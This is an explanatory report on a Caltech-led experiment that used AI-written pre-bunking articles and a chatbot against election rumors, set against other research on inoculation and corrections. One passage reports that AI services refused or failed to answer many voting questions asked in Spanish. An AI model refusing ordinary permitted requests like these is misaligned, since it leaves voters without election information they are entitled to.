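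The team's main analysis counts everyone according to the format they were assigned, including people who never typed a word. This makes the effect look smaller than it is for people who take part, but it keeps the comparison random. When the team excluded people who had barely used the chatbot or had spent less than five seconds on an article page, the immediate reduction in rumor belief grew from 0.320 to 0.463 points. The larger figure may overstate the effect, because the people who abandoned a conversation about fraud could well be the ones it was least likely to persuade. Excluding them would then leave the pre-bunk group more open to persuasion than the control group.

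YouGov randomly assigned 8,093 people to a group, but only 5,431 completed the first wave. The completion rates were similar, at 66.3 percent for the pre-bunk group and 67.9 percent for the control group. The simple difference between the groups in how rumor belief changed was 0.31 points. The team calculated that it could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.48 under extreme assumptions about who accounted for the small gap in completion rates. So uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it might have distorted its size.

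### The article against the chatbot

The table shows the treatment effects in points on the 0-to-10 scales, with standard errors in brackets. An improvement is a negative number for rumor belief and a positive number for confidence.

| Outcome | Both formats | Article alone | Chatbot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumor belief, right after | −0.320 (0.054) | −0.659 (0.178) | −0.290 (about 0.06) |
| Rumor belief, after the election | −0.200 (0.079) | −0.477 (0.268) | −0.163 (about 0.10) |
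| National count confidence, right after | 0.163 (0.039) | 0.021 (0.110) | 0.203 (about 0.04) |
| National count confidence, after the election | 0.077 (0.070) | −0.096 (0.218) | 0.082 (about 0.08) |

The figures for both formats together come from the team's main model, which adjusts for more characteristics, so they aren't exact averages of the other two columns. Linegar and colleagues don't give standard errors for the chatbot alone in the simpler models, so the ones here are approximations worked out from their other figures.

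Together, the two formats clearly weakened belief in the rumors, and part of that effect remained after the election. The immediate effect was smaller than the half-point reduction in August, but only because most people got the chatbot. The articles alone worked about as well as the August ones, even though a different model wrote them and they addressed different misinformation. This is some of the best evidence that the August result wasn't specific to one model or one set of texts.

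The team predicted in its preregistration that the chatbot would have a stronger effect than the articles. In the abstract, it describes the articles as performing "comparably" to chatbots on rumor belief. That wording is appropriately cautious given the small sample, but it is generous to the chatbot, whose estimated effect was less than half that of the articles.

The comparison is imprecise mainly because few people read the articles. The chatbot's immediate effect on rumor belief, measured in 4,808 people, has a standard error of about 0.06 points. The article's effect has a standard error of 0.178 because its 624 readers were split between pre-bunk and control, leaving only around 300 in each. The difference between the two effects has a standard error of 0.189, nearly all of it from the article group, so another 5,000 chatbot users would hardly have reduced it. Splitting the same 5,432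 people evenly between the formats would have reduced it to about 0.12.

The gap was 0.369 points in the article's favor, just short of the roughly 0.37 points needed for statistical significance. That threshold is larger than the chatbot's entire effect. Other versions of the analysis in the paper put the gap slightly above the threshold or further below it, so the article's advantage is only suggestive. The result is stronger evidence that this chatbot isn't much better than the article at weakening rumors, because the true gap could plausibly be anything from about zero to 0.75 points in the article's favor.

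Low engagement probably explains part of the gap. If the third of people who barely used the pre-bunking chatbot got nothing from it, the effect on everyone else would have been:

0.290 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 0.43 points

That is much closer to the article's 0.66, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. The conversation may have been nearly as persuasive as the article but easier to avoid. People would also avoid a chatbot on an election office's website, probably more often, since they would have no survey to finish.

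By contrast, the chatbot raised confidence in the national count by about 0.2 points right after the conversation, while the articles had no visible effect. Linegar and colleagues suggest that being able to ask questions might matter more for a broad judgment like trust than for a specific rumor. But the difference between the two is 0.182 points with a standard error of 0.118, so the articles' true effect could plausibly be as large as the chatbot's.

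Even the overall effect on trust may not be robust. When the team looked only at the 2,017 people who passed both of the survey's attention checks, the immediate reduction in rumor belief was almost unchanged at 0.316 points, but the increase in confidence in the national count fell to 0.046 (0.061), indistinguishable from zero. The smaller group makes this estimate imprecise, and the team hadn't planned the analysis in advance, but a real effect should be easiest to see in careful readers.

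After the election, the lasting effect on rumor belief was clearest among independents, at −0.350 points (0.146), compared with −0.192 (0.135) for Republicans and −0.066 (0.123) for Democrats. The differences between the groups could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in August.

### Rumors the pre-bunk didn't mention

The pre-bunks also lowered belief in rumors about the topic a person had not been assigned. For example, people who had discussed voter rolls became more skeptical of rumors about non-citizens voting. Linegar and colleagues report a reduction of 0.480 points (0.088) right away and 0.436 (0.139) after the election. Taken literally, these figures mean that the pre-bunks worked better on rumors they didn't address than on rumors they did, which would be very strange.

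The scale probably explains this. The appendix describes the measure as a single rating from 0 to 10. But the control group's average rose by only about 0.17 points after the misinformation, and the team's regression fits that rise only if the average starting score was between 9 and 10. People rated their assigned rumor at about 4.7, so a starting score that high makes sense only if the measure adds two ratings, for a maximum of 20. In that case, the reductions are about 0.24 and 0.22 points per rumor, which is slightly less than the direct effect at first and about the same after the election.

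Even halved, this result is encouraging, but the two topics are closely related. Rumors about dead voters and non-citizen voters both claim that ineligible people are on the rolls, so explaining how officials maintain the rolls helps answer both. The chatbot also had general facts about election security for either topic. A rumor about hacked machines would have been a better test.

### The winner effect

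People tend to trust the vote count more once they learn their side won, which political scientists call the winner effect. Sinclair had already co-written a study of this effect in the 2016 election. It matters here because Trump won between the two surveys.

Right after the experiment, Republicans were 0.18 points less confident in the national count than Democrats with the same starting confidence and similar characteristics. In the follow-up, they were 0.82 points more confident. This one-point swing is about six times the pre-bunk's immediate effect on trust.

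Linegar and colleagues argue that such large shifts made any remaining effect hard to detect. This is plausible, since a Republican who trusts the count because Trump won needs little reassurance about voter rolls. People also react to a result in different ways, which makes their answers less predictable. The standard error for the effect on trust nearly doubled between the two surveys, and the true effect after the election could range from slightly negative to as large as it was at first.

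But the winner effect doesn't bias the comparison by itself, because random assignment gave the pre-bunk and control groups similar shares of winners and losers. It also may not be needed to explain why the gain in trust faded, since the gain in August also disappeared by the follow-up, even though nobody had won an election in between.

Belief in the rumors also shifted, but less. Republicans went from 0.31 points above otherwise similar Democrats to 0.17 points below them, a swing about half as large. Rumors of a stolen election presumably appeal less to people whose candidate has just won. The experiment can't show what would have happened if Trump had lost. Many more Republicans would then have had a reason to return to the rumors, and a lasting pre-bunk would have been most useful.

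### What makes these conversations persuasive

Much of the interest in chatbots as a remedy for false beliefs comes from a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The researchers asked people to explain why they believed a conspiracy theory, then had a chatbot respectfully argue against those reasons. Belief fell substantially and the reduction lasted, according to a summary in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025).

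The Caltech-led team found smaller effects, which it attributes partly to the election and to limiting its chatbot to factual material about election integrity. The difference in participants was probably another reason. Costello and his colleagues were debunking beliefs that people already held and could defend. The Caltech-led chatbot talked to everyone, including Democrats, whose average belief in the rumors was only about 2.5 out of 10 and so had little room to fall. It also started with prepared arguments, while the earlier chatbot started with each person's own arguments.

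It was initially unclear whether the 2024 conversations had worked because of the counterevidence or because people were talking to something patient and unthreatening that seemed to understand. *Just the Facts*, a November 2026 paper, describes a series of variations designed to separate these explanations. The effect held up when the researchers disclosed that the AI was trying to persuade, framed the exchange as a debate or halved the length of the AI's replies. It even held up when they replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect fell substantially only when they told the AI to persuade people without using factual evidence and arguments. The paper therefore attributes most of the effect to relevant, well-reasoned counterevidence.

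This fits the Caltech-led results on rumor belief well. If the facts account for most of the effect, an article with the same facts should be about as effective as a chatbot, and it is cheaper to run. The single message isn't a perfect match for a pre-bunking article, because it was tailored to each person and an article is the same for every reader. An article may do little for someone whose doubts come from an argument it leaves out, while a chatbot can at least prompt that person to describe those doubts. A chatbot with fewer restrictions than the one in the experiment might make better use of that advantage.

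Conversations may also leave people dependent on the AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found no lasting improvement in people's ability to judge claims by themselves. The effect on other rumors in the Caltech-led experiment doesn't necessarily contradict this, since those rumors were similar enough for the same facts to apply.

### Chatbots that answer voters' questions

The team is now developing a different kind of chatbot with state officials. Linegar told Caltech that these chatbots will give voters accurate information based on their state's laws and procedures. The announcement doesn't name the states or give a launch date. Sinclair hopes tools like the team's will help election officials who are "answering phone call after phone call" about rumors.

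The 2024 experiment measured persuasion, so it provides little evidence of how well such chatbots will work. Someone who asks about a registration deadline needs the right date, and a confident wrong answer could keep them from voting.

General-purpose chatbots still get many of these questions wrong. Before the 2026 midterms, the consultancy Dewey Digital tested seven AI services for a nonprofit, using questions from Google's most common search suggestions. In the October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated, according to Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). More seriously, 5.9 percent could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

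Individual services differed widely from the average. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If each service gave a similar number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7 percent. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32 percent of the responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

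The researchers also asked about candidates' policies, backgrounds and chances of winning. Across all questions, 5.1 percent of answers contained at least one clear factual error. These figures come from an interim report, published while the project was still collecting answers. Page Gardner, the founder of Innovating for the Public Good, argued that AI systems that can't get simple facts right should not provide them.

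The chatbots have probably become more accurate, despite these errors. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that in early 2024, expert testers rated about half of the answers from several AI models as inaccurate. One model produced the false claim that Californians could vote by text message. The tests used different questions and standards, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), which examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in late 2025 and early 2026, also found that accuracy was improving. It also found that the services sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

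A chatbot that answers from a state's own rules should avoid many of these mistakes, especially those caused by outdated information. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University who studies AI and voters, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that election tools would ideally use a curated, verified database instead of pulling material from across the internet. But he was reluctant to dismiss the existing tools, because few voters will spend hours researching their options at a county office.

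Some evidence suggests that voters like this approach. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide that used data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. In a 2024 experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used the guide rated it as accurate and unbiased, and they reported a stronger intention to vote. But voters who have to ask when the polls close can't easily judge whether the answer is correct, so their ratings can't replace checking the answers against the law.

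The University of Maryland's *VIOLETS*, a chatbot built on official local election sources, is closer to what the Caltech-led team is planning. Its developers chose the November 2026 midterms in Montgomery County, Maryland, for a randomized trial of whether it helps people find, understand and trust election information.

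## How does it compare with other pre-bunks and corrections?

The Caltech-led articles seem to work about as well as other short messages against false claims, but nobody has compared them directly with another method. The closest comparison comes from experiments in the United States and Brazil, in which pre-bunks with facts about election security worked at least as well without a forewarning as with one. A more basic complaint about pre-bunking is that it may lead people to doubt true reports along with false ones.

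### Facts against statements from credible sources

Voters may trust a message more when it comes from someone with a reason to say the opposite. For example, a Republican voter has less reason to suspect bias when a Republican judge rejects Donald Trump's fraud claims. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) compared corrections from such sources with pre-bunks in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*. John Carey, a Dartmouth political scientist, also led the study of Arizona fact-checks.

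The first experiment ran in the three weeks before the 2022 midterms, with 3,772 Americans from YouGov's panel. One group read an introduction and four short articles in which leading Republicans affirmed that Joe Biden had won in 2020. A second group read a pre-bunk in the same format about mail ballots, drop boxes, voting machines and voter lists. The control group read about subjects such as sauces and hiking. The pre-bunk's facts came from CISA's "Rumor vs. Reality" page, which the Caltech-led team also used. Each pre-bunk article began with a warning that "politically-motivated groups" were using misleading tactics, much like the Caltech-led articles.

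Participants got more exposure to facts than those in the Caltech-led experiment because they read five texts and had to answer questions about them. For ethical reasons, they saw no misinformation afterward, so this experiment, like the Arizona one, measured whether a message improved people's existing beliefs.

Both messages worked at first. In the control group, 71.8 percent said Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner in 2020, compared with 75.4 percent after the pre-bunk and 76.1 percent after the Republican statements. Among Republicans, the figures were 32.5, 38.5 and 43.8 percent. The statements had an advantage on this question because they addressed it directly, while the pre-bunk was about the security of the coming election. But the pre-bunk raised confidence in the vote counts of both 2020 and 2022, while the statements clearly raised it only for 2020.

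The Caltech-led pre-bunks only reduced a fall in confidence. The US experiment included no misinformation, which probably explains much of the difference in results. It also presented more facts, which may explain some of the rest.

Carey and colleagues conclude that the pre-bunk's effects were somewhat more durable than those of the Republican statements. In December, one to two months later, people who had read the pre-bunk still gave lower estimates of fraud in 2020, while the effects of the Republican statements were no longer detectable. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, because an effect can be significant for one message and not the other even if the two don't really differ, and none of the later effect estimates was measurably different from the original one. As in the Caltech-led experiment, the pre-bunk's lasting effects were on beliefs about fraud, not confidence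 in the count.

The second experiment took place in Brazil in February 2023, about seven weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed the Congress building. The 2,949 participants read statements from Bolsonaro's allies accepting the result, a pre-bunk based on material from Brazil's electoral court, or unrelated articles. The pre-bunk improved all nine measures of confidence, fraud beliefs and factual knowledge. It also outperformed the statements on four of the six measures of confidence and fraud beliefs. But the share of participants who were confident in the 2022 election was about the same for the pre-bunk (63.4 percent) and the statements (64.2 percent), compared with 56.6 percent in the control group.

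The Brazilian statements may have been less persuasive because they were recent. Americans read about court rulings and a detailed Republican report on an election held nearly two years earlier, while Brazilians read what politicians had said soon after the vote. The Brazilian experiment had no follow-up, and its participants were richer and better educated than Brazilians overall.

Pre-bunks are also easier for an election office to produce, because the office doesn't have to find a politician willing to contradict their own party. Such a politician may also lose standing with the voters they are supposed to reassure. But an office could use both methods. Carey and colleagues suggest that a credible source who provides new facts would be especially effective, for example a Republican clerk explaining how the county checks mail ballots. None of the guidelines in the Caltech-led prompt calls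 for such a source.

### Does the forewarning help?

In a third experiment, in January 2023, Carey and colleagues went back to 2,030 people from the US panel to test the forewarning separately. They randomly assigned people to read a pre-bunk with a forewarning, the same facts without one, or unrelated articles. Among those who read unrelated articles, 19.5 percent believed false claims about elections, compared with 12.3 percent of those who read the pre-bunk with the forewarning and 10.6 percent of those who read it without. Among Republicans, the shares were 41.3, 24.4 and 19.7 percent, respectively.

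Both versions clearly reduced false beliefs, but the overall difference between them was only 1.7 percentage points. If the three groups were about the same size, that difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

The pre-bunk had a significant effect on five of six measures of confidence in elections and beliefs about fraud when it came without a forewarning, and on none when it came with one. But when the researchers compared the two versions directly, only one of the six differences was significant. The Lucy Family Institute's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections*, an announcement from one author's university, overstates the result by calling pre-bunking "significantly more effective" without a forewarning.

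The best evidence that a forewarning can do harm comes from Republicans, whose belief in false claims fell significantly less when the pre-bunk included one. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. Brian Fogarty, one of the authors, told the Lucy Family Institute that people who are warned they might be misled can become more skeptical of the message. Republicans who already regard fact-checkers as partisan could also take a line about politically motivated groups as an accusation against their own side.

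All five articles in the Caltech-led experiment open with a similar warning. Nobody read a version without it, so the experiment can't show whether the warning helped. Republicans responded to the articles about as strongly as Democrats did, so the warning evidently didn't put them off entirely, but the effect might have been larger without it.

Forewarnings may still be useful. In inoculation theory, a warning motivates people to defend a belief when someone attacks it, but Carey and colleagues never showed their participants an attack. Participants in the Caltech-led study read one within minutes. That team could settle the question by adding a group that reads the same articles without their first two sentences. Until then, the evidence slightly favors leaving those sentences out, especially for Republican readers.

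The facts matter more. Brendan Nyhan, a co-author, says in Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025) that pre-bunking works because it gives people "novel facts about how elections are secured." Gordon Pennycook, a Cornell psychologist who was not involved, reached a similar conclusion in Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab*, and his chatbot research is consistent with that.

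Earlier research suggests that corrections work better when they explain how a policy works than when they dispute its results. If so, explaining the placeholder birth dates on voter rolls should persuade more people than reporting that a recount confirmed Biden's win. The strong result of the voter-rolls pre-bunk is consistent with this.

### Warning people about AI

A warning that contains no facts about the claim may do very little. Spearing and colleagues used ChatGPT to write a one-sided article supporting trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Some participants first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can repeat human biases and invent information. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but neither it nor ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes significantly reduced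 the article's influence on how participants reasoned about the economy.

In a second experiment, debunking the article reduced its influence, but only the warning and debunking together eliminated it. The two experiments had 1,223 participants in total.

This failure is weak evidence against the Caltech-led method, because the warning was about the source and didn't rebut the economic argument. People can distrust AI in general and still be convinced by a particular argument if nobody has told them what is wrong with it. But the result suggests that officials who publish a pre-bunk should still correct the rumor once it spreads.

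### Before or after the misinformation

Researchers have rarely tested pre-bunks and debunks on equal terms. *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* (Bruns, Dessart and colleagues, 2024) did so with 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Each participant read a misleading article about climate change or COVID-19 vaccines. Some read a pre-bunk first, some read a debunk afterward, and the control group read neither.

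Pre-bunks and debunks both roughly halved the odds that people would strongly agree with the false claim, and they reduced the article's credibility about equally. Debunks did slightly better at reducing agreement and people's intention to share the article approvingly. When messages didn't name their source, a debunk lowered the proportion of people who intended to share the article approvingly by 9.2 percentage points, and a pre-bunk lowered it by 5.8.

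The pre-bunks in this study warned of common misleading strategies. A pre-bunk that answered the specific claim, as the Caltech-led articles do, might have matched the debunks. Everyone in the debunking groups also saw the correction straight after the misinformation, whereas in an election many people see a correction late or not at all.

### Short videos that teach a technique

Biddlestone and colleagues tested their three videos on manipulation techniques in 12 EU countries, about three months after the 2024 European elections. The 19,735 participants were all aged 45 or older, a group little studied in earlier inoculation research. Each watched either a video about one technique or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career, then judged a mix of manipulative and ordinary content.

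The videos made people better at telling the two apart, identifying the technique and deciding what to share. The effects were small (Cohen's d of about 0.08 to 0.38). The 50-second versions worked more consistently than the 20-second ones.

Participants completed these tasks right after watching, so the study doesn't show how long the improvement lasted. They were also more attentive than ordinary viewers, since the researchers excluded nearly 30 percent of respondents for failing attention checks. When Google measured the campaign's effect on YouTube itself, it found an average improvement of only about 1.5 percent.

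A study on Instagram produced a much larger figure. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second ad about emotional manipulation. The ad used a made-up headline linking yoga to cancer as the weakened dose. One to ten days later, a poll in their feeds asked them to identify the technique in a headline. Of the 806 people who answered, half had seen the ad. Those who had seen it chose the correct answer 59.6 percent of the time, compared with 38.2 percent in the control group. Five months later, the figures were 66.4 and 44.0 percent.

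There are good reasons to doubt that the effect of such a short ad lasted five months, which would be remarkable. Instagram's advertising system didn't allow true random assignment, and the researchers polled only ad-group users who had watched at least half the video. About 0.9 percent of the people they targeted in that group answered, compared with 0.2 percent in the control group, so the two sets of respondents may have differed in other ways besides seeing the ad.

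The people who answered five months later were probably not the same ones either. The control group's score also rose by about 6 points without the ad, which suggests that the later respondents were already better at the task.

The poll had one question with two possible answers, and the control group scored worse than chance. The question may therefore have been confusing. If so, the ad might partly have taught people how to interpret the question. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that recognizing a technique is only a first step toward resisting misinformation.

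### Why the effect sizes can't be ranked

The table compares the main experiments by what participants saw and when the researchers last measured the effect.

| Study | What people saw | Main measures | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-led experiment | One article, then misinformation | Belief in a rumor, confidence in the count | 1 to 3 weeks later, with about 30% of the effect on belief remaining |
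| Carey and colleagues, first US experiment | Five texts, no misinformation | Confidence, beliefs about fraud | Up to 3 months later, with some effects on fraud beliefs at 1 to 2 months |
| Carey and colleagues, Brazil | Five texts, no misinformation | The same, plus true and false statements | Immediately |
| Bruns and colleagues | A pre-bunk or debunk, with misinformation | Agreement, credibility, sharing | Immediately |
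| Biddlestone and colleagues | One video, then manipulative and ordinary content | Spotting manipulation, sharing | Immediately |
| van der Linden and colleagues | One video ad | Naming a technique | 5 months later, probably with different people |

Instagram's effect of 21 percentage points can't be directly compared with the Caltech-led effect of half a point, because there is no sensible way to convert a share of correct answers into points on a 0-to-10 belief scale. Cohen's d puts results from different scales into a common unit, but its value depends on which standard deviation the researchers use. The Caltech-led result has two possible values for this reason.

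The tasks also differ in difficulty. Someone who has just watched a video on fearmongering has been told what to look for when quizzed on it. It is harder to make people doubt a rumor they may have believed for four years, so a small change in belief could matter more than a large improvement on a quiz.

The control groups matter too, because a pre-bunk has a rise in false belief to prevent only if participants also read misinformation.

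The Caltech-led experiment tests durability better than most studies do because it has a follow-up. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined 42 studies, 35 of which measured the effect immediately.

### Do people end up doubting true information too?

A pre-bunk can make people reject more false stories either by improving their ability to tell true from false or by making them more suspicious of everything. Studies that report only how people rate false stories can't show which happened.

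Suppose someone judges 10 false stories and 10 true ones, and rejects 6 of the false ones and 2 of the true ones. If, after playing a game about misinformation, they reject 8 of the false ones but also 4 of the true ones, they judge 14 of the 20 stories correctly, the same as before.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, separates these effects. It calls the ability to tell the two kinds apart discrimination, and the general tendency to answer "true" or "false" response bias. A common measure of discrimination is d′, the difference between two shares after converting each to a position on a bell curve, written z. Here, the shares are the false stories rejected and the true stories rejected:

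Before: z(0.6) − z(0.2) = 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09

After: z(0.8) − z(0.4) = 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09

The person's ability to tell true stories from false ones (d′) hasn't changed, so they have only become more suspicious. If they had still rejected only 2 of the true stories, d′ would have risen to 1.68.

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) applied a more flexible version of this method to five earlier studies of two inoculation games, Go Viral! and Bad News. When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games didn't make players better at telling them apart. Players rated all news as more false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that this could be harmful, since rejecting sound evidence about COVID-19 vaccines is arguably worse than believing that 5G towers cause the disease.

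New data in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* supported the same conclusion. The main exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, where players of Bad News became better at telling true headlines from false ones. But all of them rated one set of headlines before the game and a second set afterward, so the second set may just have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. They found no significant improvement, although they had too few participants to rule out a very small one.

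Interventions other than games may also make people doubt true claims. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States, most of these messages reduced belief in false claims. Most also reduced belief in true claims, both there and in Poland. The effects in Hong Kong weren't significant, and all the US effects were gone a week later.

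Hoes and colleagues point out that most people see far more reliable news than misinformation, so even a slight increase in general suspicion could do more harm than good. However, their fact-checks did improve Americans' ability to tell true claims from false ones. None of their messages was an inoculation, so the study raises a concern about pre-bunking but did not test it.

### The reply from inoculation researchers

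Supporters of inoculation, including van der Linden and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, responded with a larger analysis that used the critics' approach. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable information without making them more suspicious in general.

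This is strong evidence, but Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the group tends to use false headlines with unusually obvious signs of manipulation, participants could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news. Combining more of the group's studies would not remove such a flaw. Stafford doesn't claim to have found such a flaw, and praises the analysis for its open data and preregistration.

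Another analysis reached the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media-literacy training made people more inclined to call information false but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for correct answers did improve their ability to tell the difference.

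Both analyses are large, so sample size is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The choice of experiments and headlines probably matters more, though the question remains open. Some inoculation researchers already seem to take the criticism seriously. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, including van der Linden, added exercises to the games to improve players' judgment.

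Most of this argument concerns games and videos that teach techniques, so it applies only partly to the Caltech-led articles, which mainly give facts about one rumor. Evidence on factual election pre-bunks is more reassuring. In Brazil and in the forewarning experiment, Carey and colleagues' pre-bunks made people better at recognizing both true and false statements about elections. But those statements closely matched what the articles taught, so the result doesn't show how readers would treat accurate news on other subjects.

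The riskiest part of a Caltech-led article is probably its closing advice to be wary of shocking claims, which resembles general media-literacy tips. Researchers could usefully test this by showing readers an accurate report of a serious counting error, such as the one in Antrim County, and seeing whether they dismiss it. The team has not yet reported its own data on belief in true facts.

Van der Linden co-wrote the Caltech-led paper, the EU video study, the Instagram study and the meta-analysis that answered the critics, and he helped design Bad News. The four papers are therefore not four independent confirmations. This doesn't make their findings wrong, and a leading researcher would naturally appear on many papers in a small field. The US-Brazil experiments are a better outside check because their five authors worked on none of those papers. The experiments support giving voters facts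 about election security in advance, but not the forewarning that inoculation theory adds.

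## What would it take to work in a real election?

The tool only writes the pre-bunking article. People and institutions would still have to notice the rumor, find out what really happened, publish the article and get it to voters before the rumor reaches them. No election office appears to have reported using the tool in the November 2026 midterms.

### From the first post to a voter's screen

The table breaks the full system that Linegar and colleagues imagine in their preprint into steps.

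| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Notice a new rumor | A person or a separate monitoring system |
| Find out what really happened | Someone with access to the records or the people involved |
| Supply trusted facts and an example of the rumor | The user |
| Write the forewarning, weakened dose and refutation | The tool |
| Check the draft | The user |
| Publish it under a name that voters trust | An election office or another public communicator |
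| Reach voters who haven't seen the rumor | A social media platform, news outlet or advertiser |

Many election rumors are predictable. Renee DiResta, who has studied them for several election cycles, writes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that stories such as dead voters, destroyed ballots and suspicious machines return every election with new details like the location. An election office could prepare pre-bunks for these stories months ahead and have plenty of time to check them. The tool's speed would hardly matter, but it could still help by adapting the pre-bunks to each county's procedures.

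Speed matters more when a rumor starts with a new incident. Suppose a video posted on election night seems to show a worker hiding ballots. A language model can write an article about it in about a minute, but first somebody has to establish where and when the video was filmed and ask the worker what they were doing. If that takes a day, faster writing removes only a small part of the delay. DiResta points out that officials are too busy running the election that day to update their websites each time a video goes viral.

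By the time the office has its facts, many voters will have watched the video. Its article will then be a pre-bunk for some readers and a debunk for others, and the office can't tell which. The article is still worth publishing because corrections also work, but the August 2024 experiment tested only pre-bunking.

Reaching people is probably the hardest step. If 5 percent of voters in a county with 200,000 registered voters read the election office's pre-bunk, it would reach 10,000 people. Even if all of them met the rumor minutes later, the experiment's immediate effect of five or six fewer believers per hundred would mean about 500 to 600 fewer believers, or roughly 0.3 percent of the county's voters. Doubling the readership would help as much as doubling the article's effect, and it is probably easier.

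Linegar and colleagues suggest that social media companies could work with academics and government agencies to develop pre-bunks at key moments, such as the weeks before an election. The companies would be well placed to help because they know which posts each user has seen. But they are less interested in doing so than they used to be. According to DiResta, X's owner, Elon Musk, frequently amplifies election conspiracy theories, and other platforms have retreated from their election integrity policies.

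That leaves local news, paid advertising and the office's own website and mailings. An article of several hundred words doesn't suit most of these. Linegar told Caltech that the team is exploring shorter formats, including social media posts and videos. Van der Linden's Instagram study suggests that a short ad can get a pre-bunk into people's feeds, but that ad taught viewers about a manipulation technique and didn't answer a specific rumor. A 20-second video on voter rolls would have little room to explain placeholder dates, and that explanation may be why the longer article worked.

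### The loss of the CISA page

The tool's articles depend on the facts the user supplies. In the experiment, these came from CISA's "Rumor vs. Reality" page, which began as "Rumor Control" in 2020. That year Chris Krebs, then CISA's director, and his staff used it to answer viral claims that felt-tip pens spoiled ballots and satellites changed votes. DiResta considers the page highly useful because CISA was in touch with officials in the places where rumors were circulating and had the staff to publish explanations quickly.

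The Trump administration removed the page, according to Scientific American. Linegar and colleagues cite an archived copy from January 7, 2025, and the page was gone by the time they revised their preprint in June. The removal most likely came after Trump returned to office on January 20.

The administration doesn't seem to have explained this decision, but the reason isn't hard to guess. The page had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election, which was part of the reason he fired Krebs, according to Michigan Public (2025). Republicans later accused CISA of overstepping its role and infringing on conservatives' free speech, which its leaders vehemently denied. On the first day of his second term, Trump signed an executive order on "ending federal censorship." In February 2025, CISA's acting director ordered a review of every election security position and program, including work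 on misinformation, CBS News reported.

By March 4, CISA (2025) had told a Democratic congressman in a letter that it had paused all its election security activities and was reviewing the related products and services. The review probably covered its public page answering election rumors, although the letter doesn't mention the page.

The Internet Archive and the New Jersey State Library still have copies of CISA's *Election Security Rumor vs. Reality*, but archived copies don't reflect later changes to election law. Even the original was of limited use against local rumors. It described safeguards that are common across the country, and CISA stated that it was not trying to address claims about particular jurisdictions and referred readers elsewhere for those.

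Those other sources are the natural replacement for the federal page. CISA pointed readers to the National Association of Secretaries of State, the National Association of State Election Directors (NASED) and their own state and local officials. In comments to Scientific American, Carey and colleagues suggested NASED and the National Conference of State Legislatures. CISA's *Rumor Control Page Start-Up Guide* (2023) recommended CISA's page to state and local governments as a model for their own. A county page explaining how that county handles missing birth dates would be better material for the tool than the federal page was, but somebody in each county would have to write it.

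Replacing the people behind the page is harder. When a rumor in Ohio is about events in Arizona, an Ohio official needs a quick way to check it. CISA used to run an Election Day situation room where officials could share information, but it didn't open one for the November 2025 elections. Votebeat's *Election officials say trust with CISA is broken* (2026) describes a patchwork of informal phone calls, email lists and association meetings in place of the old national system.

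In September 2026, 40 days before the midterms, CISA published a new election security plan that mainly covers threats such as hacking, insiders and bomb threats (Swenson, 2026, *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms*). On the eve of the vote, the New York Times expected the agency to be largely absent and said this would weaken the federal government's ability to help states respond to problems such as online hoaxes (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms*). Two years earlier, CISA had updated reporters every few hours on problems around the country.

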